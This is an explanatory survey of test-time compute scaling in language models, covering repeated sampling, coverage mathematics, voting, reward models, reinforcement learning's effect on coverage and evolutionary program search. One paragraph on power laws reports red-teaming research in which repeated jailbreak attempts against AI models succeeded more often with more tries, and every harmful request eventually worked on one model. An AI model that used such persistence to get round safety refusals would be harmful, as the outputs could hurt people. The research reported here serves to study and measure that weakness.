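# Test-time compute scaling for language model outputs: methods that need an external reward and methods that do not

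## What is test-time compute scaling, and what counts as an external reward?

Test-time compute scaling means using more computation while a language model works on a given question, to get a better answer from the same model. For years, developers improved language models mainly by adding computation before use, making the models bigger and training them longer. With test-time compute scaling, the model may write a longer chain of reasoning, make a hundred attempts instead of one, revise its work, or merge several drafts into a new one. Most of these methods leave the model's weights, the numbers set during training, unchanged.

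Some methods need a signal from outside the model to rate its answers, such as a test suite for a program, and others do not. Some keep improving accuracy with more computation, while others stop improving after a few dozen attempts or even reduce accuracy. These differences are connected, because a large pool of candidate answers helps a user only if something selects a correct one.

### How a model samples an answer

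A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The software turns the logits into probabilities, draws one token at random according to them, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the answer ends. A setting called the temperature, $T$, controls how random the draw is. If $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, the probability of drawing it is

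$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

If two candidate tokens have logits 2 and 1, the first has a probability of 0.73 at $T=1$, 0.88 at $T=0.5$ and 0.62 at $T=2$. At $T=0$ the software always takes the token with the highest logit, so a hundred requests would give the same answer. Methods that draw several answers therefore use a positive temperature. A different token early on can change the rest of the solution, so the answers may differ in substance as well as in wording. The exact temperature can matter too. In *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025) found hard competition problems that a model solved at one temperature but never at another, with 1,024 attempts at each.

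The probability that a single answer is correct has the name pass@1. Coverage, or pass@N, is the share of problems for which at least one of N answers is correct. If a problem has a pass@1 of $p$ and the draws are independent, the chance of at least one success is $1-(1-p)^N$. A model that succeeds 5% of the time will thus succeed at least once in 50 attempts with a probability of 92%. To measure coverage, researchers usually draw a larger pool of $M$ answers, count the $C$ correct ones, and compute the chance that a random handful of N contains at least one of them:

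$$\text{pass@}N = 1 - \binom{M-C}{N}\Big/\binom{M}{N}.$$

With two correct answers in a pool of ten, pass@5 comes to 78%. Averaging over all problems gives the coverage for a benchmark.

Coverage assumes that someone can recognise the correct answer. A user normally wants a single answer, and choosing it from the pool is called selection. Majority voting selects the most common final answer. Best-of-N selects the answer with the highest score from a scorer, which is anything that rates or accepts candidates. Both methods can miss a correct answer that is in the pool. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) drew up to 10,000 answers per problem from the model Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, a set of competition-style problems. Between 100 and 10,000 answers, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. Over the same range, the largest gain in the share of problems answered correctly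 using voting or a learned scorer was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

### Parallel, sequential and hybrid arrangements

A model is asked which is larger, 9.11 or 9.8. The answer is 9.8, but the model will get it wrong if it compares 11 with 8.

In a parallel arrangement, the model answers the question several times, and no attempt has access to the others. If three of five attempts end in 9.8 and two in 9.11, a majority vote returns 9.8. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard set-up as drawing the answers independently, then taking the majority answer, or the best one where a verifier is available. The attempts can run at the same time, which keeps the wait short, but a useful step in one attempt cannot help the rest.

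In a sequential arrangement, the model looks again at what it has already written. Wu (2025) gives an example with this same question in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, appending the word "Wait" each time the model was about to stop so that it would continue. The model first answered 9.11. After one "Wait" it lined up the decimals and arrived at 9.8, and after another it went back to 9.11. Whether the extra work helped depended on when the model stopped, and the procedure gave no indication of when to stop. Self-refinement, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answer, is also sequential, as is writing a longer chain of reasoning before answering.

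Hybrid methods combine breadth with revision. The model might write five answers to the question, read them a few at a time, and write a new answer from each group. If one draft lines up 9.80 under 9.11 and another doesn't, the model can use the better step in its new answer. *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models* (Venkatraman, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduced Recursive Self-Aggregation, which repeats this process over several rounds. Tree search is also a hybrid method. It extends several partial solutions and drops the weak ones, so it needs a way to tell which are weak.

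### Degrees of external reward

An external reward is a score, from a source outside the answering model, for answers to the problem at hand. The strongest kind comes from an exact checker, which accepts every correct answer and rejects every wrong one. A pocket calculator would be enough to check the question about 9.11 and 9.8. The proof checker Lean comes close to an exact checker for formal mathematics. It mechanically verifies each step of a proof, but it can't check whether the formal statement is the one its author intended.

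Most software comes with a weaker check, a finite list of inputs and expected outputs, so a faulty program can pass if none of the tests triggers the fault. Partial tests can still help a lot. In *Fewer Bits, More Tries*, Malach (2026) let a model with 7 billion parameters make eight attempts at each programming problem and chose among them with public tests or model-generated tests. The small model roughly matched a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family on one benchmark and beat it on three others. Generated tests are a less clear case of an external reward, however. The program runs outside the model, but if the answering model also wrote the expected outputs, those are only its own guesses.

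*Test-Time Self-Play* (Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues, 2026) compares real test suites with artificial verifiers of different strengths, which reject none, a quarter, half or three quarters of the wrong programs. Sampling more programs and filtering them helped mainly when the verifier was strong enough to reject the wrong ones.

Where no test exists, developers can train a reward model on human preferences or on solutions with known outcomes to predict how good or how correct an answer is. A process reward model does the same for each step of a solution. The scores are estimates, and *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) reports that they are fairly good on typical answers but can go wrong on unusual ones, for instance by favouring a certain kind of formatting.

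The remaining methods use no outside signal. A model can grade its own candidates, on the assumption that judging a solution is easier than producing one. A variant that needs less compute uses the probabilities the model gave to its own tokens, as in *Consilience for Verifier-Free Test-Time Scaling* (2026). Other methods have no explicit score and check answers only implicitly. Majority voting relies on the right answer recurring more often than any particular wrong one, and rewriting relies on the model keeping the sound steps and dropping the faulty ones. Plain voting also needs answers that can be compared, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters, which rules out essays and most code.

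These weaker degrees matter because exact checkers are rare. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) lists the few domains with a usable verifier, including proofs, code with tests and numerical problems with an answer key, and notes that even a test suite measures a proxy for correctness.

### Two borderline cases

A model with extra training in verification falls between a reward model and a model that grades itself. Classifying it by which model does the scoring is more workable than classifying it by how it was trained. Its scores are an external reward if it is a separately trained copy scoring another model's answers, but not if it is judging its own. Venkatraman, Jain and their co-authors count it as external because someone has to train the verifier. There is a good case for this, since the training data carry information about right and wrong that the original model may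 have lacked. But developers also train today's reasoning models on problems with checkable answers, so by the same reasoning nearly every such model would count as its own external verifier.

Voting on programs is the other case that is hard to classify. Two correct programs rarely have the same text, so Launer, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Majority Voting for Code Generation*, compare what the programs do. They run every candidate on a set of test inputs, discard those that crash or run out of time, and return the program whose outputs agree most with those of the others. The method needs no expected outputs, and a language model can supply the inputs. Running the programs provides information from outside the model about what each one does, but no reward for correctness, so the method belongs with voting. The one exception is that discarding programs that crash is a very weak test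 of correctness.

### What "keeps rising" means

Plotting accuracy against computation gives four basic shapes. In one, accuracy rises over the whole tested range. Brown, Juravsky and their co-authors gave a model repeated attempts at SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults, and the share it fixed rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, as judged by the projects' own tests. In another, accuracy levels off. Bay and Yearick sampled 256 answers from a small Llama model for each of 500 MATH problems. Voting levelled off at 45% after about 64 answers, while coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct answer, climbed to 88%.

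In a third shape, accuracy rises and then falls. Yu and colleagues used a reward model to choose among answers to grade-school mathematics problems, and accuracy peaked at 79.3% before falling to 71.5% at N = 512. Finally, accuracy may fall from the start. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) added irrelevant numbers to trivial counting questions, and Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning grew longer. They designed the tasks to bring out such failures, so the result shows that this shape exists but is little evidence of how common it is.

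The early part of a scaling curve does not reliably predict the rest. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) shows that under an imperfect scorer, accuracy can rise and then collapse, or dip and then recover. A rise can also be an artefact of the experiment. Wu began with a length limit that a model's answers rarely exceeded, then lowered it step by step, which cut more answers short and reduced accuracy. Plotted against the length allowed, such results form an upward curve, but its top is only the accuracy the model achieves without a limit.

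For the same reason, improvement over a tested range does not prove that improvement will continue indefinitely. Wu and colleagues found that the coverage of the model Qwen3-4B on AIME 2025, a mathematics contest, improved steadily up to 1,024 attempts. The model solved no more problems when they continued to 13,312. It did produce some new correct answers, but a check of the reasoning with GPT-5 showed that these were guesses, which can be right by luck because the contest's answers are whole numbers below 1,000.

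Charts of accuracy against computation often use a logarithmic scale for the horizontal axis, and Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* warns that many readers have become excited by misreading them. A straight line on such a chart means that each equal gain in accuracy requires multiplying the computation by the same factor, perhaps ten. For methods that a model learned in training, Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, uses as a reference point the most computation the model regularly spent on one task during training. One can then ask how far past that amount the gains continue and how steep they remain. Tillman believes that early reasoning models such as o1 gained little beyond it, and that laboratories began to overcome this limit only within the past year, perhaps only in some domains.

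### What to count as computation

Researchers measure computation in samples, tokens, time or money, and the choice can reverse a comparison between methods. Ten parallel answers of 1,000 tokens each and a chain of ten revisions of the same length both produce 10,000 tokens. Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, distinguish this total from the number of tokens that must be generated one after another, which sets the minimum wait. That number is 1,000 for the parallel answers and 10,000 for the revisions. A method that uses more samples can also cost less money. At 2024 prices, Brown and colleagues paid 10.80 dollars for five attempts per problem on SWE-bench Lite with a DeepSeek model, and 39 dollars for one attempt per problem with GPT-4o. The DeepSeek model solved more of the problems (29.62% against 24.00%). A count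 of samples also leaves out the computation used to run the scorer.

The table sorts the main families of methods by the two questions. This classification is provisional until checked against the evidence on each family.

| Family of methods | External reward for the problem? | Does accuracy keep rising? |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling with an exact checker | Yes, exact | Rises over wide tested ranges |
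| Search that builds on scored attempts | Usually yes | Probably, while the scores stay reliable |
| Best-of-N with a reward model | Yes, learned | Saturates, or rises and then falls |
| Search or selection with a process reward model | Yes, learned, for each step | Open |
| Majority voting | No | Saturates |
| Self-refinement | No | Doubtful; answers can flip back and forth |
| Aggregation, including Recursive Self-Aggregation | No | Rises in first results; limit unknown |
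| Test-Time Self-Play, which trains the model on practice problems of its own making | No; code execution scores only the practice problems | Rises early, then levels off |
| Longer reasoning within one answer | No, at the time of answering | Varies with the model and the task |

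## How far does repeated sampling go when an exact checker picks the answer?

With an exact checker, the model generates answers until the checker accepts one or it has made N attempts. The user receives a correct answer whenever at least one of the N attempts would be correct, so accuracy equals coverage. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$ per attempt, N independent attempts all fail with probability $(1-p)^N$, so coverage is $1-(1-p)^N$, as given earlier.

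For a single problem, this curve rises fast. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, a 95% chance of at least one success takes about $3/p$ attempts, or roughly 30 if $p$ is 10% and 300 if it is 1%. The assumption that attempts are independent holds up well. Bay and Yearick compared five sampling sessions on the same 500 problems and found that each problem's success rate hardly changed between sessions.

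### Why a benchmark improves more slowly

Because a benchmark mixes easy and hard problems, a model's average success rate is a poor guide to how much more attempts will help. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) gives the example of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has an average success rate of 27% on 128 MATH problems. If every problem had that rate, ten attempts would give a coverage of $1-0.73^{10}$, or 96%. Coverage calculated from the measured rate for each problem is only 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128. Even if ten attempts solved all of the other 84, coverage would be 66%.

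When problems differ in difficulty, more of them remain unsolved than if every problem had the average success rate. This is because $(1-p)^N$ is convex in $p$, so its average over many problems is at least as large as its value at the average $p$. Extra attempts on an easy problem are mostly redundant and don't help solve the hard ones.

The shape of the benchmark's curve follows from averaging the chance of failure over all problems. If $f(p)$ is the density of success rates, the miss rate, meaning the share of problems still unsolved after N attempts, is

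$$M(N)=\int_0^1 (1-p)^N f(p)\,dp.$$

A convenient choice for $f$ is the beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1:

$$f(p)=\frac{p^{\alpha-1}(1-p)^{\beta-1}}{B(\alpha,\beta)}.$$

The constant $B(\alpha,\beta)$ makes the total probability equal to one. When $\alpha$ is below 1, the density piles up near $p=0$, which represents a large group of very hard problems. Multiplying by $(1-p)^N$ only changes the exponent $\beta-1$ to $\beta+N-1$, so the integral is another beta constant:

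$$M(N)=\frac{B(\alpha,\beta+N)}{B(\alpha,\beta)}\approx\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha}\quad\text{for large }N,$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial. The miss rate for one problem falls exponentially, but the miss rate for the benchmark falls as a power of N. The reason is that the problems still unsolved after N attempts are mostly those with a success rate below about $1/N$, and under a beta distribution the share of such problems is proportional to $N^{-\alpha}$.

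For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, Bay and Yearick report an average success rate of 0.27 and a correlation of 0.48 between the results of two attempts at the same problem. These two figures determine a beta distribution with $\alpha\approx0.29$ and $\beta\approx0.79$. It predicts a coverage of 59% after ten attempts, close to the measured 61%. Its predictions for more attempts are too low, at 79% after 100 attempts (82.9% measured) and about 94% after 10,000 (98.44% measured). With this $\alpha$, halving the miss rate takes $2^{1/\alpha}$, or about eleven, times as many attempts. For a single problem, by contrast, each halving of the chance of failure takes the same number of extra attempts.

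### *Large Language Monkeys* and later work

Much of the later research uses the data that Brown and colleagues released with *Large Language Monkeys* in 2024. The title alludes to the theorem that a monkey typing at random for long enough will produce any given text. Repeated sampling was not new then, and the programming system AlphaCode had already shown gains up to a million samples per problem. Brown and his co-authors measured the effect over a range of tasks and models. They used five sets of problems:

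| Task | Content | What decided whether an answer was correct |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 128 grade-school word problems | Answer key |
| MATH | 128 harder word problems | Answer key |
| MiniF2F-MATH | 130 formal mathematics problems | The proof checker Lean |
| CodeContests | Competitive programming problems | Hidden test cases |
| SWE-bench Lite | Real faults in software projects | The projects' own tests |

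On the first four tasks, they drew 10,000 answers per problem from the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama-3-Instruct. On SWE-bench Lite, they made 250 attempts with DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, each a session of reading and editing files. Coverage rose smoothly on all five tasks. GPT-4o beat all three models when each had one attempt, but with enough attempts each of the three overtook GPT-4o's single attempt. The 56% on SWE-bench Lite also exceeded the best single-attempt result at the time, 43%.

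Repeated sampling also helped much weaker models. It raised Pythia-160M's coverage on MATH from 0.27% to 57%, and Gemma-2B's on CodeContests from 0.02% to 7.1%. For a fixed number of arithmetic operations, the smaller Llama model had higher coverage than the larger one on MiniF2F-MATH, GSM8K and MATH. On CodeContests, the larger model was almost always the better choice.

The GSM8K and MATH figures assume a perfect checker, which a user would not have. Majority voting, best-of-N with a reward model, and voting weighted by the reward model's scores all choose without the answer key. These methods stalled on MATH, as described earlier, and they also levelled off at around 100 samples on GSM8K. Most of the correct answers in the pool were not flukes, however. The team read 105 of the smaller Llama model's GSM8K solutions that ended in the right answer, and over 90% used valid reasoning, so a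 better scorer would have had sound solutions to choose from.

The automatic checkers had faults too. On SWE-bench Lite, 11.3% of the problems had tests that could give different results for the same program. On CodeContests, 35 of the 122 problems with known Python solutions had tests that rejected at least one of those solutions. Iyengar's analysis shows that if a checker accepts a correct answer with probability $\tau$, the chance of success per attempt drops from $p$ to $\tau p$, and about $1/\tau$ times as many attempts make up for it. More attempts don't help if the tests reject every correct program the model can write. A checker that accepts wrong answers does more harm, because it caps accuracy however many samples are drawn.

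Brown and his co-authors found that the formula $\exp(aN^b)$, with $a$ and $b$ negative, described most of their coverage curves, though it fitted Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MiniF2F-MATH poorly. They did not explain why the formula worked. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) supplied the explanation used above in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*. They confirmed on the original data that the failure rate on each problem falls exponentially with the number of samples. They also proved that the negative logarithm of coverage, which nearly equals the miss rate once coverage is high, follows a power law $N^{-b}$, with $b$ now positive, if the density of success rates near zero behaves like $p^{b-1}$. The converse holds under mild conditions, so a power law in the results is evidence that the success rates of very hard problems are distributed this way.

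The theory also explains an exception. When other researchers repeatedly tried to get AI models to comply with harmful requests, success usually followed a power law in the number of tries, but it rose faster with Llama 3 8B. Every request in the set worked on this model within the budget, so no group of nearly impossible requests slowed the curve down. Schaeffer and colleagues also used the distribution of success rates for forecasting. In tests on synthetic data, fitting that distribution gave the power law's exponent with about a tenth of the error of fitting the curve directly, which is equivalent to using two to four orders of magnitude less computation.

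Problems also differ in difficulty for more capable models. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4 nano fixes 67.0% of the faults in SWE-bench Verified with one attempt, and 79.0% in at least one of eight attempts. If all the faults were equally hard for the model, eight attempts would fix more than 99.9% of them.

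### Problems with almost no chance of success

Extra attempts help mainly on problems in one band of difficulty, which depends on how many attempts are already planned. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz, 2026) defines a problem's hardness as the number of attempts that gives a 63% chance of solving it, which is about $1/p$ for hard problems with success rate $p$ per attempt. It shows that one more attempt adds most on problems whose hardness equals the number already planned. Much easier problems are already solved by then, and one more attempt is unlikely to solve much harder ones. With 100 attempts planned, the benefit of another is at least 37% of its maximum only for success rates between about 0.16% and 3%. Planning ten times as many attempts shifts this band to problems ten times as hard. A benchmark's coverage keeps rising only while it has problems in the band.

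If the model can never solve a share $\pi_0$ of problems, coverage levels off at $1-\pi_0$. A model that gives every token some probability will eventually write any answer, but not within any practical budget. Many systems also discard the least likely tokens before each draw, which makes some answers impossible. A success rate of zero is hard to tell from a tiny one. None of the eight Pythia models that Brown and colleagues tried on CodeContests solved any problem in 10,000 attempts at each, but for any single problem that result is still compatible with a success rate of up to about 0.03%. Brown and colleagues suspected that the models had seen too little code in training, which more sampling would not fix.

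Adding a second model has limited benefit because the same problems tend to be hard for different models. Iyengar found a correlation of 0.80 between the success rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B on individual MATH problems. Giving part of the budget to another model helps only if that model does better on the problems the first one still fails, regardless of its average score.

### Mixing temperatures

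The attempts can also be too similar. Wu and colleagues tried to get more varied answers by sampling at many temperatures. With four Qwen3 models on five benchmarks, they drew 1,024 answers per problem at each of twelve temperatures from 0.1 to 1.2, plus a single answer at temperature zero. On average, the combined pool contained a correct answer for 7.3 percentage points more of the problems than 1,024 answers at the default temperature of 0.6. Coverage rose from 60.0% to 73.3% for Qwen3-4B on AIME 2025, and from 97.0% to 97.8% for Qwen3-8B on 500 MATH problems.

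The combined pool is also about twelve times as large, so part of the gain could come from the extra attempts alone. The best evidence against this is the AIME 2025 run mentioned earlier, in which going from 1,024 to 13,312 answers at one temperature solved no additional problems. Spreading the answers over several temperatures raised the score by 6.67 points, but that is only two of the contest's 30 problems.

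Some of the differences between temperatures may also be due to chance. In one of the team's examples, the model had to count the zeros of $\sin(7\pi\sin(5x))$ between 0 and $2\pi$. It succeeded twice in 1,024 attempts at temperature 0.7 and never at 0.9. If the true success rate were two in 1,024 at both temperatures, all 1,024 attempts would still fail about 14% of the time.

Orly and colleagues studied the question in finer detail, typically sampling 1,500 answers per problem at each of 16 to 38 temperatures, for four models and three benchmarks. For nearly every problem, the success rate had a single peak across temperatures. They then computed the best possible division of N attempts among the temperatures. This division beat any one fixed temperature by about 10% for at least some values of N, but most of the advantage disappeared when they chose the best single temperature for each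 N.

Suppose two problems have different best temperatures, each giving a success rate of $p_E$, and a compromise temperature gives both a success rate of $p_C$. With a budget of $N$ attempts per problem, splitting the attempts between the two best temperatures gives each problem $N/2$ attempts at its own best temperature, while the compromise gives each problem $N$ attempts at the lower success rate. For small success rates, splitting wins only if $p_E > 2p_C$. This is uncommon because problems of similar difficulty usually have overlapping ranges of useful temperatures. Someone who knows the budget can therefore tune one temperature for it. When tuning is impractical, spreading the attempts evenly over a range of temperatures is a decent fallback, since some of them will land near the right value.

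### The cost of checking

Studies of coverage often leave out the compute used for checking. Iyengar, for example, counts running tests as zero compute, but counts a call to a language model judge as one full generation. If checking an answer takes as much compute as writing it, a fixed budget allows half as many attempts. On a slow power-law curve, the loss in coverage is moderate. In the beta example for MATH, going from 100 attempts to 50 raises the miss rate from about 21% to 26%, and getting back to 21% would require doubling the compute budget.

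An exact checker also saves computation if answers are checked as they arrive, because sampling can stop as soon as one passes. In the same example, a limit of 100 attempts per problem results in an average of only about 30, since the easy problems are solved early. Drawing all 100 at once shortens the wait but loses this saving. However, Brown and colleagues point out that many answers to one prompt can share the work of processing it and run in large batches, which makes each answer cheaper than a separate request to a chatbot.

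### Does reinforcement learning shrink coverage?

Developers usually train reasoning models on checkable problems using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which updates the weights to make successful attempts more likely. This raises pass@1, but researchers disagree about its effect on coverage at large N.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models trained with reinforcement learning with their starting models in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with few attempts, but the starting models overtook them at tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter starting model led its trained version by about nine points at 128 attempts. Over one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%,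 while coverage at 256 attempts steadily declined.

Lucky guesses do not seem to be the cause. Among the hardest GSM8K problems each model solved, the team found at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 with the starting model and 23 of 25 with the trained one. The pattern also held for programs, which rarely pass a full set of tests by luck. Training makes a model's answers more alike, but raising the trained model's temperature to restore variety recovered only a little of the lost coverage.

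A small example shows how training can have this effect. Suppose a model uses one of two strategies on each attempt. Strategy A solves 80% of the problems, and strategy B solves the other 20%. At first the model picks A 60% of the time, which gives a pass@1 of 56% and a coverage of 99.9% after ten attempts. Training rewards A more often, until the model picks it 95% of the time. Pass@1 is now 77%, but coverage after ten attempts is only 88%, because the success rate on problems that need B has fallen from 40% to 5%. Another hundred attempts would solve most of the problems that were lost, so the loss is permanent in practice only if the model almost never picks B.

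Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, proves a general version. If each strategy is the only one that works on some problems, any gain in pass@1 must lower the success rate on some of the problems. If, in addition, only strategies with below-average success can solve the hardest problems, the starting model must overtake the trained one at some N. The result depends on both conditions. When one strategy is at least as good as the rest on every problem, concentrating on it doesn't lower the success rate on any of them.

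Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, describes how rare solutions can get lost during training. A typical update draws eight attempts per problem. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, all eight fail in 92% of cases, and nothing in the update favours the rare solution. Updates on other problems still change the same weights and can make that solution even rarer. To counter this, Zhou first draws eight answers from the untrained model. If none is correct, training does not reward attempts at that problem and instead penalises the model for moving away from its original behaviour on it. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B, averaged over three training runs for the trained versions.

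| Benchmark | Version | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH | Starting model | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| Omni-MATH | Ordinary training | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| Omni-MATH | Training with the safeguard | 29.0% | 73.0% |
| MATH500 | Starting model | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| MATH500 | Ordinary training | 74.1% | 97.2% |
| MATH500 | Training with the safeguard | 75.6% | 97.8% |

Ordinary training loses 0.8 points on Omni-MATH, barely more than the variation between runs, and nothing on MATH500. Adding the safeguard raised both measures. Under the first of Liu's conditions, however, training that doesn't let performance drop on any problem cannot improve pass@1. So either real strategies overlap more than the theorem assumes, or the starting model would catch up only beyond 256 attempts.

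Other results contradict the general claim more directly. Wu and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B with Polaris-4B-Preview, a version with further reinforcement learning, on AIME 2025. The gap narrowed as the number of attempts grew to 128, but the starting model never fully caught up when all its attempts used the same temperature. It matched the trained model only when its attempts were spread across several temperatures. *AuXSpec* (2026) reports a much wider gap for a 27-billion-parameter model that writes formal specifications of programs. After 256 attempts, the trained model had solved 96.3% of the problems and its starting model 85.7%, which is less than the trained model solved in eight attempts. The trained model solved 33 problems that the starting model did not, and missed only one that the starting model solved. This is a single model on a specialised task, but the difference is far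 too large to be noise.

Coverage can also grow when training brings in solutions from outside. Yue and colleagues found higher coverage at every N in a model trained on the written solutions of a stronger one. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), a teacher guides the model on problems at the edge of its ability, and reinforcement learning then consolidates what the model has learned. Both pass@1 and pass@256 improved for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. Since the teacher supplied new ways of solving the problems, this does not show that reward alone would have found them. Training can therefore raise or lower coverage, and a developer who plans to draw and check 256 answers should compare models at 256 attempts, because the model that does better at one attempt may do worse at 256.

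## What does search gain by building on scored attempts?

Search over whole solutions lets an attempt build on an earlier one that almost worked, which repeated sampling does not allow. A scorer rates each finished attempt as a whole, rather than its separate reasoning steps, and the better attempts become starting points for later ones. Such a search needs an external reward that scores a near miss higher than a hopeless attempt.

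### One round of program search

The current systems descend from FunSearch, which Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. One problem they gave it was to find large cap sets. A cap set is a collection of points with coordinates 0, 1 or 2, no three of which lie on a line. Mathematicians know the largest possible size only up to six dimensions. The language model writes only a function that gives each point a priority. A fixed program then adds points one at a time, always taking the highest-priority point that does not complete a line. Larger sets score higher.

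FunSearch keeps its programs in several separate populations, called islands. In each round, it picks one island and draws two programs from it as parents, favouring high scores and short code. The prompt shows both programs, labelled version 0 and version 1 in order of score, and ends with the opening line of version 2, which the model completes. The evaluator then runs the new program on a set of inputs and combines the results into one score. FunSearch discards programs that crash, run too long or give invalid output. It stores the rest with their scores, and they can become parents in later rounds.

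With about a million samples, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, larger than any known before. The model's weights stayed the same, and the results did not depend much on which model the team used.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) applies this loop to code in any programming language. The user supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator, as *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), the programs that AlphaEvolve improved were mostly search algorithms. One compute-intensive call to the language model could therefore produce a procedure that tests many candidates with little compute. Open-source successors include OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and *CodeEvolve* (2025). *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search*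 (2026) builds on OpenEvolve to look for grids of zeros and ones that contain as many ones as possible without a forbidden pattern.

### Why a graded score helps

Suppose a solution needs five improvements, and each attempt has a 10% chance of making the next one. An independent attempt must make all five at once, with probability $0.1^5$, so success takes 100,000 attempts on average. If a scorer detects each improvement and the next attempt can build on it, each improvement takes ten attempts on average, or 50 in total.

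A pass-or-fail checker would not give this advantage. A program with four of the five improvements would get the same zero as an empty file, so the search would have no basis for keeping the better one. The calculation also assumes that every improvement raises the score and that none leads to a dead end. Real searches don't always meet these assumptions, which is why FunSearch keeps some lower-scoring programs as possible parents.

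### Training the model on one problem

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve change only the model's prompt. TTT-Discover, introduced in *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026), also updates the model's weights during the search, using the scores on that single problem. A run makes 25,600 attempts in 50 rounds of 512 and costs about $500 with the open model gpt-oss-120b.

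Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the average score, but here only the best solution matters. TTT-Discover therefore maximises

$$J=\log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta R}\right],$$

where $R$ is an attempt's score and a larger $\beta$ puts more emphasis on the top scores. Leaving aside a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, the update weights each attempt by

$$\frac{e^{\beta R}}{\mathbb{E}[e^{\beta R}]}-1.$$

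If three attempts score 1, 2 and 3, training to raise the average score gives them weights of −1, 0 and +1. With $\beta=2$, the weights are −0.95, −0.65 and +1.60, so the update also steers the model away from the middle attempt. The method chooses starting points based on the best score that each stored solution has led to, plus a bonus for promising solutions it has rarely tried.

The team switched these components on and off for one task, which was to write a fast GPU program for an operation used in protein-structure prediction. Every version of the method made the same number of attempts.

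| Version | Best running time (microseconds) |
|---|---|
| Independent attempts | 5,352 |
| Weight updates, every attempt from scratch | 5,274 |
| Building on scored attempts, no weight updates | 2,061 |
| Both | 1,203 |

Most of the gain came from building on earlier attempts. Updating the weights without reusing them achieved almost nothing, but doing both brought the time below the best human entry's 1,371 microseconds. This is only one task, but the gap between 5,352 and 2,061 microseconds is too wide for small differences in tuning to explain.

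On other tasks, independent attempts came closer. One such task is to lower an upper bound in a 1955 problem of Paul Erdős about overlaps between sets of numbers. AlphaEvolve had reached 0.380924 with older models. The best of 25,600 independent attempts by gpt-oss-120b reached 0.380906, and TTT-Discover reached 0.380876. OpenEvolve, with the same model and number of attempts, reached only 0.380965, but its long prompts caused many answers to be cut off. Independent sampling may have done well here because each attempt was a program that could run for up to ten minutes to optimise its own answer, which meant that much of the search took place within a single attempt.

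TTT-Discover fell short of AlphaEvolve's record on one inequality and did not beat the best human entry on a second chip-programming task. It works only with graded scores.

A formal proof either passes or fails, but easier versions of the theorem can supply intermediate goals. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that generates many variants of a hard problem and trains on its attempts to prove them. Lean checks each attempt. On two sets of competition problems, extending an ordinary tree search from two minutes to twelve hours on one of Google's AI chips raised the share solved by more than ten percentage points. Training on variants added another 15 points, but took hundreds of chip-days per problem.

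### Agents that share their progress

In the systems described so far, a fixed procedure decides which attempts to build on. Park and colleagues instead let the agents decide, where an agent is a language model that can run commands and react to the results. The researchers gave each team of identical agents the same task and a shared directory, with no leader or assigned roles.

Each agent first claims a numbered slot and writes down an approach that no other agent has taken. It then adds findings, failed ideas and measured scores to shared logs. The instructions allow it to adopt another agent's approach mainly when that approach has a clearly better measured result or its own is stuck, and even then it should keep one difference. After three attempts without improvement, it should switch to a fundamentally different idea. The baseline is the best result from the same number of agents working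 alone.

| Task | Independent agents | Communicating team |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, 3 agents (share of games solved) | 1.4% | 4.6% |
| ARC-AGI-3, 5 agents (share of games solved) | 2.2% | 8.0% |
| Packing shapes, Sonnet 4.6, 3 hours (share of area filled) | 0.883 | 0.945 |
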